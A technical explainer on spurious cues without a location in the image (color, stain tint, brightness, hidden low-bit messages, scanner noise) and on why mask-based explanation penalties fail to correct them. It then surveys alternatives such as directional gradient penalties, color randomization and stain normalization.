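# Correcting image classifiers that rely on color, texture, frequency and other cues with no location

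## Spurious cues that have no location in the image

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as healthy tissue or tumor. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their decision rule from labeled examples. Training favors any rule that labels those examples correctly. If something irrelevant happens to accompany a class in the training images, a rule based on it can score as well as a rule based on the real evidence, and networks tend to learn whichever is simpler to fit.

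Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network trained on them can learn to recognize grass and then fail on a cow standing on a beach (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*). Grass is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. Shortcuts are also called spurious cues, confounders or Clever Hans features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.

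A spurious cue such as grass has a location in the photograph, so a person can outline it, and a whole family of corrections depends on someone doing so. A digital color image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for the red, green and blue channels. A region mask is a second grid of the same size, whose non-zero entries mark the pixels that the model should ignore (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*).

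Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) report in *Interpretations are Useful* that colorful patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the cancerous ones in a public collection of skin-lesion photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). A network trained on the collection therefore learns to associate a patch with a harmless lesion. They outlined the patches automatically by dividing each image into regions of similar color and keeping the regions whose average color was far from skin tone. Because the patches sit beside the lesions, blacking them out leaves the lesions intact.

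### What "non-localized" means

Take an image x without the cue and the same image x′ with the cue added. The cue is localized if, for each image, there is a set S of pixels that meets two conditions:

- x and x′ differ only inside S, so S contains the whole cue;
- S holds none of the evidence for the true class, so S contains only the cue.

A cue is non-localized if no set of pixels covers the cue without also covering evidence for the true class. The whole image always covers the cue and the empty set always avoids the evidence, so the difficulty is in meeting both conditions at once. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between localized and unlocalized biases. Its "correct" mask for an unlocalized bias covers the full image, including the evidence.

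### Four cues that nobody can outline

Colored digits are the simplest laboratory case. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a dataset built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other. A quarter of the labels are then flipped at random, so even a classifier that read the shapes perfectly would be right only 75% of the time. Each digit is either red or green, and the color agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set. A rule that used color alone would therefore average 85% on the training sets and score 10% on the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, so it had learned mostly color. The same kind of network trained on grayscale copies scored 73.0% on the test set. A mask could not have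 replaced the grayscale conversion, because the color and the shape are in the same strokes and hiding one would hide the other.

Stain color is a cue of this kind that occurs naturally. Pathologists dye thin slices of tissue with hematoxylin and eosin to make the cells visible under a microscope. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that the color depends on the formulation of the dyes and how long the laboratory applies them. The scanner's calibration changes it further. The resulting tint covers every cell, including malignant ones. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) use Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with and without breast cancer metastases. They take images from two hospitals, one with pinkish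 slides and the other with more purple ones, and select them so that the hospital nearly determines the diagnosis. A similar correlation could arise without selection if one hospital mostly screened healthy people and the other mostly treated cancer patients.

Dreyer and colleagues built the other two. They took hand X-rays, from which a model estimates a child's age group, and brightened images of one class only. They replaced each pixel value v with min(255, 0.7v + 76.5). Black rises to about 76, a middle gray of 128 rises to 166, and white stays the same. Every pixel that was not already white changes, in both the bones and the background.

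Their last cue is nearly invisible to people. A computer stores each channel value as eight binary digits, or bits, and the last few barely affect how the image looks. Dreyer and colleagues converted a text message into bits and wrote it over the last two or three bits of the pixel values in ISIC skin images, again in one class only. Overwriting three bits changes a value by at most 7, for example from 200 to 207. Networks still learn to use this cue readily.

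Each of the four cues can be described compactly, for example by the balance between channels, the overall brightness, or the last bits of each pixel value, even though none has a location in the image. This makes it possible to correct for them.

### Cases near the border

A cue can cover most of the image and still be localized. Delzer and Bender also use a synthetic set called Squares, in which a small red square sits on a plain background. The brightness of the square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. The background fills most of the image, but a mask over everything except the square contains only the cue, apart from some mild added noise.

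*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by placing birds from one photo collection on land or water scenes from another, so each bird's outline is already known. In an ordinary photograph of a cow, grass shows between the legs and blurs into the hooves. The grass is bounded only by the animal's outline, which two people would draw differently. Delzer and Bender list background texture together with color casts as non-local. Under the definition above, it is better to call it localized with a fuzzy edge, because a mask will work about as well as somebody can outline the object. When the misleading texture is on the object itself, it covers the same pixels as the object's shape, as in Geirhos and colleagues' image of a cat with the skin of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant.

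Scanner noise is a clear example of a cue with no location, since it covers the whole image. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, imitate it by adding a small random value to every pixel. The noise also damages the evidence beneath it. Even a network trained on noise-free images did markedly worse on noisy ones, and Boland and colleagues suspect this is because texture information was lost. With real scanners, a model's output for the same piece of tissue can change with the scanner that digitized it. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that foundation models for pathology, large networks pretrained on many slides, still have this problem.

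Apparent gender is the hardest cue to locate in an image. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, blond hair is correlated with being female. Sagawa and colleagues count only 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training images, so a network can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair color. Delzer and Bender point out that gender in a face is a compound of beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup, none of which determines it alone. An annotator could outline each part, but a mask over all of them would hide much of the face and the hair, and the hair is needed to classify its color. Dreyer and colleagues, also working with CelebA, found a network that used a narrower cue, the collar of a suit, as a sign that the hair was not blond, and a collar is easy to outline. Whether a cue is localized therefore depends on which feature the network uses, not on the name of the attribute, and finding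 that feature usually takes some investigation.

### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes the pixel values, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last gives a score for each class. A layer's activations are the vector of numbers it computes for a given input, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. A brightness shift changes almost every pixel, but it may move the activations of a deep layer mostly in one consistent direction. Whether it does has to be tested empirically.

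Cues also show up at different depths in a network. Boland and colleagues attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers of networks trained on chest X-rays and measured how confident each classifier was. When noise tracked the diagnosis, the excess confidence appeared in the earliest layers. When a small square tracked it, little excess confidence appeared until later layers. They attribute this to noise being a low-level feature that the network barely has to process.

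A gradient measures sensitivity. For a small change d to an image x, the output f changes by approximately the gradient times the change:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d

The gradient at a pixel measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. The gradient with respect to activations measures the response to a small change in latent space. An input-gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and this term grows with the gradient at the masked pixels. The best-known form is called "right for the right reasons" (RRR). If the mask covers the whole image, the penalty applies to the evidence as well as the cue.

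### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the problem

Developers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts share the same accidental patterns. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels can all pass a test drawn from the same source. Only testing on images that break the pattern can distinguish these rules, and the network in their example had learned position.

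When experimenters can insert the cue at will, they can test the classifier on two sets of images, a clean set in which no image has the cue and a biased set in which every image has it. Dreyer and colleagues found that VGG-16, a standard network, scored 78.8% on clean X-rays and 49.8% on brightened ones. With the hidden message, the score fell from 76.2% to 34.9%.

When the cue occurs naturally, a better method is to divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and cue value. Two classes and two stain colors give four groups. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the groups' accuracies, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. If the cue matches the class in 98% of images and a model uses only the cue, its overall accuracy is 98%, its average group accuracy is 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

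Real networks come close to this. Delzer and Bender trained networks on 800 images each, in which the cue matched the class 98% of the time. They kept the version of each network that did best on 200 validation images, which were held back for choosing between versions and had the same bias.

| Dataset | Cue | Plain accuracy, biased validation images | Average group accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test |
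|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Camelyon17 | stain color by hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

The 99% accuracy for stain color reflects two errors in 200 images. Both errors were in a group of only two images, so the classifier got one of the four groups entirely wrong while its overall accuracy barely changed. Gender did less harm than the other cues, probably because it is a complicated feature and so the classifier is less likely to use it as a shortcut.

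Sagawa and colleagues use "average accuracy" to mean overall accuracy on data distributed like the training set. Their ordinarily trained networks reached 97.3% by that measure on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but their worst-group accuracies were 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively.

The same inflation occurs in hospital data, not only in constructed benchmarks. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict clinical and genetic features from slides of six cancers. They first split the slides without regard to hospital, then repeated the experiment with each hospital's slides on only one side of the split. Of the 56 features that seemed predictable at first, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable. Some of this drop may reflect real differences between patient populations, but the group's simulation suggested that staining and digitization were the main cause.

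Newer models have the same problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, trained simple classifiers on the outputs of current pathology foundation models, using healthy tissue from one Dutch hospital and tumor tissue from another, then tested them with the hospitals swapped. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random tumor image above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 by chance. Without stain correction, the AUC fell to nearly zero, meaning that the classifiers almost always ranked healthy images above tumor images.

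### Two ways of correcting without a location

One way to correct such a model is to vary the cue in the training data. If images appear in random colors, styles or frequency patterns, those cues stop predicting the class and the network gains nothing by using them. This requires a transformation that changes the cue but preserves the evidence for the class, which can be written in one line for brightness but not for apparent gender.

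The alternative is to leave the images unchanged and suppress the cue inside the network. This means finding the direction in which the cue shifts the activations, then either removing the activations' component along that direction or penalizing the model's sensitivity to it. Someone has to label which images contain the cue, but not where it appears in them. The method also assumes that the cue and the real evidence point in roughly perpendicular directions in latent space, as Delzer and Bender note for the version that removes the component. This assumption is less reliable with small datasets.

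## Why region masks and pixel-gradient penalties miss these cues

The RRR penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Write image n as a list of numbers x_nd, one for each pixel and channel. Let p_nk be the probability that the network assigns to class k, and let y_nk be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The mask entry A_nd is 1 if the network should ignore the number x_nd, and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues train the network to minimize

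L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the ordinary classification error, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term is the penalty, the sum of the squared gradients at all masked numbers.

Ross and colleagues chose not to require large gradients at the relevant pixels because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and the gradients should be small for an image far from the boundary between classes. They recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms of the loss are about the same size, which meant setting it to 1000 in most of their experiments.

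The method assumes that the wrong reason occupies pixels that the right reason does not. Ross and colleagues' own test, Decoy MNIST, satisfies this assumption by construction, because each handwritten digit has a small gray square in a random corner. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With masks over the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

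A later benchmark of six mask-based methods, by Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, agrees. The gradient penalty raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8% on decoy digits. On a set of clothing images with the same kind of decoy it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, which is as good as training without decoys. Friedrich and colleagues deliberately used only cues that are spatially separable from the evidence, so their benchmark can't show what happens with the others. (The penalty sometimes fails on separable cues too. Rieger and colleagues tried it on the colored patches in skin images, and the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.75, although memory limits kept them from searching widely for good settings.)

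No mask can separate a non-localized cue from the rest of the image. An empty mask switches the penalty off, and a full one penalizes sensitivity to every pixel. Ross and colleagues point out that a full mask can improve generalization on its own, but it doesn't favor one reason for a prediction over another. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests on brightened X-rays and images with hidden messages, the penalty with full masks had little or no benefit.

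### Two pixels and two colors

It is tempting to think that a cleverer mask would help. A very small example shows that it would not.

A simple example uses images with two pixels, each with a red and a green channel, written as (r₁, g₁ | r₂, g₂). In the training data, class A images have pixel 1 lit in red, and class B images have pixel 2 lit in green. The position of the lit pixel stands in for shape and is the real evidence, while its color is a shortcut. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the four numbers and predicts class A if the sum is positive.

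A pure color rule has weights (1, −1 | 1, −1), so red counts for A and green for B wherever they appear. A pure shape rule has weights (1, 1 | −1, −1), so any light at pixel 1 counts for A and any light at pixel 2 counts for B.

| Image | Input | Total, color rule | Total, shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, training | (1, 0 \| 0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| B, training | (0, 0 \| 0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| A, colors swapped | (0, 1 \| 0, 0) | −1, wrong | +1 |
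| B, colors swapped | (0, 0 \| 1, 0) | +1, wrong | −1 |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and only the shape rule survives the swap.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights. For the color rule, the squared gradient is 1² + (−1)² = 2 at each pixel. For the shape rule, it is 1² + 1² = 2 at pixel 1 and (−1)² + (−1)² = 2 at pixel 2. A mask over either pixel or both therefore adds the same penalty to both rules. Masking single channels doesn't help either, because each of the four weights squares to 1 in both rules. The rules differ only in the signs of their weights, and the penalty discards the signs by squaring each weight separately.

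Ross and colleagues' formula uses log probabilities instead of raw totals, but this makes no difference here. If the totals are converted to probabilities in the usual way, taking the logarithm multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends only on the total. That factor is the same for both rules on the training images, where the totals are +1 and −1 under either rule.

The penalty does favor some classifiers over others, but no choice of mask leads to the shape rule. To give the two training images totals of +1 and −1, a classifier needs a weight of 1 on r₁ and −1 on g₂. The other two weights are free. If the mask covers them, the penalty pushes them to zero. The result, (1, 0 | 0, −1), is the average of the color rule and the shape rule. It gives both color-swapped images a total of 0, so it can't classify them.

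### The shortcut doesn't show in a heatmap either

Someone has to notice a shortcut before anyone can draw a mask for it, and the usual tool for noticing one, a saliency map, also shows only locations. A saliency map, or heatmap, highlights the pixels that mattered most for a prediction. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a network on digits whose color gave away the class. It scored 100% on the training set and 23% once the colors no longer matched. They looked at the heatmap for a zero that the network had labeled a nine because it had the color of the training nines. The heatmap highlighted the strokes of the digit, where a person would want the network to look.

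*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) shows that three kinds of heatmap highlight the same area for a classifier of big noses and a classifier of pointy noses. In a user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often, and color and background less often, than participants who didn't. Heatmaps may therefore steer people away from noticing a color shortcut.

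Stammer and colleagues also tested whether better masks would fix the network. Their dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. Class 1 scenes contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always gray in the training images, but its color is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on held-out images with gray cubes and 70.3% on the test images. Stammer and colleagues then supplied exact outlines of the relevant objects in every training image and penalized any mismatch between outline and heatmap. This penalty is similar to Ross and colleagues', but it rewards the right region instead of punishing the wrong one. The heatmaps moved onto the right objects, but test accuracy barely changed, at 70.8%.

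On a larger version with seven classes, the same correction raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%. Perhaps it helped more here because some of the classes depend on where the objects are, which an outline does show. But an outline around a gray cube can't separate the cube's shape from its color, because both are inside the outline.

### Gradients still hold the answer

Gradients can still contain the necessary information. In the two-pixel example, the color rule and the shape rule have different gradients, but the mask can't represent the difference.

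Instead of asking how much the output changes when any number at a pixel changes, one can ask how much it changes when the pixel shifts from green toward red at constant total light. That shift is the direction (1, −1). The sensitivity along it is the gradient at the pixel multiplied by the direction:

- color rule: (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 2 at pixel 1, and the same at pixel 2;
- shape rule: (1)(1) + (1)(−1) = 0 at pixel 1, and (−1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 0 at pixel 2.

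A penalty on the square of this sensitivity is positive for the color rule and zero for the shape rule. It also selects the shape rule from all the classifiers that fit the training data. With the weights on r₁ and g₂ fixed at 1 and −1 as before, the penalty is zero only if the two weights at each pixel are equal, which gives (1, 1 | −1, −1).

The idea of penalizing a derivative along a chosen direction is older than Ross and colleagues' method. It is known as tangent propagation, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) explains the reasoning: if a transformation of the input should leave the prediction unchanged, the derivative in the direction of that transformation should be zero. The original version used slight rotations and translations of images. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) gives the penalty as

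Σ_i Σ_v ‖J_i v‖²

where J_i is the matrix of derivatives of the class outputs with respect to the numbers in image i, and v runs over the directions that should not matter. Ross and colleagues' mask is roughly the special case in which every v changes a single number in the image. A color shift changes two or three numbers at once, in fixed proportions, and so no mask can represent it.

A mask works if we first change coordinates. In the two-pixel example, we can replace r and g at each pixel with the total light u = r + g and the color balance c = r − g. The color rule then becomes c₁ + c₂ and the shape rule becomes u₁ − u₂. The color cue now has its own coordinates, so a mask over c₁ and c₂ penalizes only the color rule.

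Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, transform a network's input to explain the network, though not to correct it. They take an invertible transformation T, such as the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and treat the network f as a function of the transformed input s = T(x), namely f(T⁻¹(s)). They can then measure the importance of a band of frequencies as easily as that of a patch of pixels. In a simulation where the label depended on a single frequency, their preferred importance measure failed to find that frequency in 0.4% of 500 datasets, and a popular gradient-based measure failed in 4.2%.

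There is also direct evidence that Ross and colleagues' penalty can correct a color shortcut when color has its own coordinate. Besides the ordinary network, Stammer and colleagues built a two-stage classifier. The first stage turns a scene into a table of each object's size, shape, color and material, and the second classifies the scene from that table. They used a single rule, that gray should never matter, to apply the penalty to the table's "gray" entry for all images and classes. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%.

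The average over all three classes rose from 81.7% to 83.3%, well within the spread of the results, so the correction repaired one class but was not a general improvement. It also depended on a first stage that Stammer and colleagues had pretrained on scenes with labeled objects. Nothing comparable comes with a typical set of tissue slides or X-rays.

The difficulty is finding coordinates or a direction that separates the cue from the evidence. We can write down this direction at each pixel for a color cast, but not for a hidden message or apparent gender, which is why Dreyer and colleagues penalize sensitivity along a direction in latent space.

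### Giving single pixels zero importance

Before that work, Rieger and colleagues tried to correct reliance on color from pixel space, without specifying a color direction. Their experiment on colored digits, which used contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), is one of the earliest attempts to correct a non-localized cue with an explanation penalty.

CDEP does not use gradients. It relies on contextual decomposition, which splits a network's class scores into a part β that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part γ that contains everything else. The split runs through the network layer by layer. Where a layer multiplies by weights, β and γ go through the multiplication separately, and the layer's constant term is shared out in proportion to their sizes. Where a layer sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU, the rule is

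β_new = ReLU(β)
γ_new = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

β contains what the group would contribute by itself, and γ contains any effect that depends on the group together with its surroundings. Training then penalizes the difference between β, converted to probabilities, and a target importance that the user supplies.

For the skin-lesion patches, the group was the patch and the target was zero. Colored digits have no such region, so Rieger and colleagues used single pixels as the groups, again with a target of zero. They reasoned that a single pixel can only represent color, while a shape needs several pixels. If single pixels may not contribute, the network has to rely on interactions between pixels. Penalizing every pixel of every image would have taken a lot of computation, so they sampled pixels for each training batch, favoring positions where digits usually have ink.

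Each of the ten digits had its own color in the training set, and the test set inverted the colors. Guessing would score 10%. Using a small standard network with two convolutional layers, Rieger and colleagues compared CDEP with Ross and colleagues' penalty and with a penalty on expected gradients, another gradient-based measure of importance. They also ran the methods on Decoy MNIST, and averaged all results over thirty runs.

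| Training method | Test accuracy, colored digits | Test accuracy, Decoy MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty (RRR) | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Expected-gradients penalty | 10.0% | 97.8% |
| CDEP | 31.0% | 97.2% |

The gradient penalty nearly solved the task with separate squares and made no difference to the task with colored strokes, as the two-pixel example suggests. The networks trained with expected gradients reached 10.0% only when the penalty was strong enough to make them give the same answer for every image, so that figure is not a partial success.

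CDEP raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, and accuracy rose as the penalty became stronger, which suggests that the penalty reduced the network's reliance on color. Still, the corrected network misclassified more than two thirds of the digits. Rieger and colleagues present the task as a toy problem for measuring reliance on color and acknowledge that converting the images to a single channel would solve it easily. Stammer and colleagues call the improvement slight and object that the penalty is specific to this task.

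Friedrich and colleagues found another reason for caution when they replaced the correct masks on decoy digits with arbitrary ones. The gradient penalty's gain fell from 19.9 percentage points to 3.3, as it should if the masks matter, but CDEP's gain barely changed, from 18.2 points to 17.8. They conclude that CDEP probably fails this sanity check. A similar control on the colored digits would show how much of the 31% comes from targeting single pixels and how much from penalizing the network in general.

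The result is also from 2019, and later work has mostly taken other approaches. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) calls a latent-direction penalty the state of the art in this family of methods, and Delzer and Bender got their most consistent results in 2026 by training on generated counterexamples.

Even if the 31% were much higher, the trick would only suit cues that a single pixel can carry. Rieger and colleagues write that it stops a model from using local cues "such as color and texture", but this seems wrong for texture, which is a relation between neighboring pixels. One pixel from a zebra is black or white, and the stripes exist only in how the values alternate. The penalty leaves interactions between pixels available, so a network whose single pixels have zero importance can still use stripes, elephant skin or any other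 texture. The penalty might even push a network toward textures.

The trick also assumes that single pixels don't contain the real evidence. This fails in the two-pixel example, where the "shape" is the position of one lit pixel, so a penalty on isolated pixels would again treat the color rule and the shape rule alike. Handwritten digits fit the assumption well. Stained tissue fits it less well because hematoxylin colors cell nuclei blue or purple, so a pixel's color is partly a laboratory artifact and partly a sign of what is in the tissue.

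## Color: randomizing it and removing it

Color randomization shows the network each training image in many different colors and keeps the label the same. Write ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) for the loss of network f on image x_i with label y_i. Ordinary training minimizes the average of this loss over the N training images. Color randomization draws a color change t at random from a chosen set of changes and minimizes

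(1/N) Σ_i E_t [ ℓ( f(t(x_i)), y_i ) ]

where E_t is the average over the random changes. In practice the training program draws a new t every time it loads an image. Nobody has to label which images contain the cue.

The two-pixel example shows why this can work where a mask fails. Suppose t swaps an image's red and green channels with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the image unchanged. The color rule gets the swapped images wrong and the shape rule gets them right, so the shape rule has a lower randomized loss.

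Randomizing color removes a color shortcut if two conditions hold. The changes must keep the label correct, as when a red 3 turns green and is still a 3. They must also be large enough to cover the difference between the classes' colors, so that both classes end up with the same range of colors. If the changes only made reds slightly more orange, color would still predict the class, and the network would still benefit from using it.

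### The usual operations

Hue is a color's position on the color wheel, with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. Saturation is a color's distance from gray. Brightness jitter multiplies all pixel values by a random factor, and contrast jitter moves them away from or toward the image's average. A channel swap reorders the red, green and blue channels. Grayscale conversion replaces the three numbers at each pixel with one.

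*Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) gives a typical recipe. With probability 0.8, it changes brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and shifts the hue by up to 0.1 in either direction, which is 36 degrees if 1 stands for a full turn of the color wheel, as is usual. It also converts an image to grayscale with probability 0.2.

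Whether an operation removes a shortcut depends on the colors involved. Suppose the objects in one class are pure red and those in the other pure green, or that they are pure yellow and pure blue:

| Operation | Red against green | Yellow against blue |
|---|---|---|
| Hue shift of up to 36 degrees | cue remains | cue remains |
| Hue shift to anywhere on the wheel | cue removed | cue removed |
| Random channel order | cue removed | cue remains: yellow has two lit channels, blue has one |
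| Grayscale | cue remains as brightness | cue remains as brightness |

Even a full hue rotation would not remove a shortcut based on saturation, such as pale red against vivid red. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppress color with grayscale and random channel order to measure how much networks depend on it, and find that they rely on it heavily for medical images. They note that reordering the channels leaves the intensity unchanged, which is why it fails to remove the difference between yellow and blue.

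### What grayscale leaves behind

Grayscale conversion removes hue, but it can turn a color cue into a brightness cue. The usual formula weights the channels by roughly how bright they look to people:

luminance = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

With channel values from 0 to 1, grayscale conversion turns pure yellow (1, 1, 0) into 0.299 + 0.587 = 0.886 and pure blue (0, 0, 1) into 0.114. A network that used to separate the two by color can now separate them as light gray and dark gray.

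Brightness jitter can close the gap only if it is strong. With factors between 0.6 and 1.4, the yellow objects never fall below 0.53 and the blue ones never rise above 0.16. The two ranges meet only once the factors span about 0.23 to 1.77. Another option is to draw the three channel weights at random for each image. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, for example, yellow becomes 0.2 and blue becomes 0.8.

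The choice of weights matters for the colored digits. The luminance formula gives a red digit a brightness of 0.299 and a green one 0.587, so the shortcut would survive as a difference in brightness. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the network trained on grayscale copies came close to the 75% ceiling, so the conversion used there evidently left no such difference. Adding the red and green channels with equal weight would remove it. For the same reason, Rieger and colleagues' remark that a single channel would easily solve their ten-color task is true only if the conversion gives all ten colors similar grays.

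### Two color cues that surprised researchers

Color can also provide an unintended solution when there are no class labels. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task built from the images themselves before people adapt it to the task they care about.

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut pairs of neighboring patches out of photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They hoped this would require recognizing objects, since it is easier to place a cat's ear relative to its face if you know what a cat looks like. A line continuing from one patch into the next would reveal their relative position, so they left a gap of half a patch between the two and randomly shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels.

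These precautions were not enough, because of chromatic aberration. A lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green channel slightly toward the center of the image relative to red and blue. The size and direction of the misalignment depend on the patch's position relative to the lens. A network that detects the misalignment can work out the absolute position of each patch, and from those, the patches' relative position.

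To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates directly. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the center. They then tried two corrections. Color projection removes the green-magenta component of every pixel. Let a = [−1, 2, −1] be the green-magenta axis, and multiply each pixel's color by

B = I − aᵀa / (aaᵀ)

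where I is the identity matrix. Pure green (0, 1, 0) becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and magenta (1, 0, 1) becomes (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), so both turn gray, while a difference between red and blue passes through unchanged. After projection the error rose to 0.321. That is still better than guessing the center, perhaps because some aberration remained or because ordinary content, such as sky, also gives away a patch's position.

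Color dropping keeps one randomly chosen channel of each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise. The cue is a misalignment between channels, so a model can't detect it from one channel alone. Hue jitter would only recolor the fringes that the misalignment causes, and grayscale would blend the misaligned channels into slightly smeared edges.

On a standard object-detection benchmark, networks pretrained with projection scored 45.7 and those pretrained with color dropping scored 46.3, against 39.8 for the same network without pretraining. Both pretrained versions include a color correction, so these scores don't show how much the correction contributed. Projection and dropping also discard color that could be useful. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) therefore uses the Lab color space, which separates lightness from color. This keeps the detail in lightness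 but loses some spatial detail in color, where human vision is less sharp.

The second case is SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). It makes two randomly altered views of each photograph and trains a network to match each view to its partner among thousands of views of other photographs. Chen and colleagues then judge what the network has learned by training a linear classifier on its outputs.

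When random cropping is the only alteration, two views of the same photograph usually have similar color histograms, meaning that each pixel value appears about as often in one as in the other. Chen and colleagues showed that histograms alone are enough to tell photographs apart, and they conjecture that networks use them to match crops without learning much about the content. They also found that networks trained with a single kind of alteration matched the pairs almost perfectly but learned poor representations, which fits this conjecture.

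Their remedy was to distort the colors of each crop at random. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that cropping and color distortion together led to 56.3% accuracy, while color distortion alone led to 18.8%. It argues that color changes bring different images of a class closer together mainly when a view shows only one kind of thing, and that cropping makes such views more common.

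In a separate experiment, raising the strength of the color distortion from one eighth to the full setting also helped SimCLR, lifting its accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same increase lowered the accuracy of an ordinary network trained with class labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, although longer training recovers about half a point. Color gives a network a shortcut for matching crops, but it is often real evidence for naming the objects in photographs, and randomizing it removes some of that evidence.

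### Stain color: normalizing it or randomizing it

The tint of a stained slide is a color cue with well-understood physics. Each dye lets through a certain fraction of the light, so when dyes overlap the fractions multiply and their logarithms add. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, convert each channel value I into an optical density and split the result into dyes:

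OD = −log(I / I₀)
OD ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R

Here I₀ is the value for unobstructed light, typically 255. The vectors s_H and s_E describe the colors of hematoxylin and eosin, i_H and i_E are the amounts of each dye at the pixel, and the last term is the remainder that the two dyes don't account for. A layer of dye that lets half the light through has an optical density of 0.69. Two such layers let a quarter through and have a density of 1.39.

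Stain normalization uses this to make every slide look as if one laboratory had produced it. The widely used Macenko method has five steps:

1. Convert the pixels to optical density.
2. Find the plane that best fits these densities, and locate the two dye vectors in it.
3. Compute the amount of each dye at each pixel.
4. Recombine those amounts with the dye vectors of a reference slide.
5. Convert the result back to red, green and blue.

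The Reinhard method instead matches the slide's overall color statistics to those of the reference, and the Vahadane method estimates the dye vectors with a different factorization.

Stain augmentation instead increases the variety of tints during training. The program separates the dyes with a fixed matrix, randomly changes the amount of each one independently, and converts the image back. In *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) state the coverage premise for this case as a formula, which requires the color distribution after augmentation to contain both the training and test colors.

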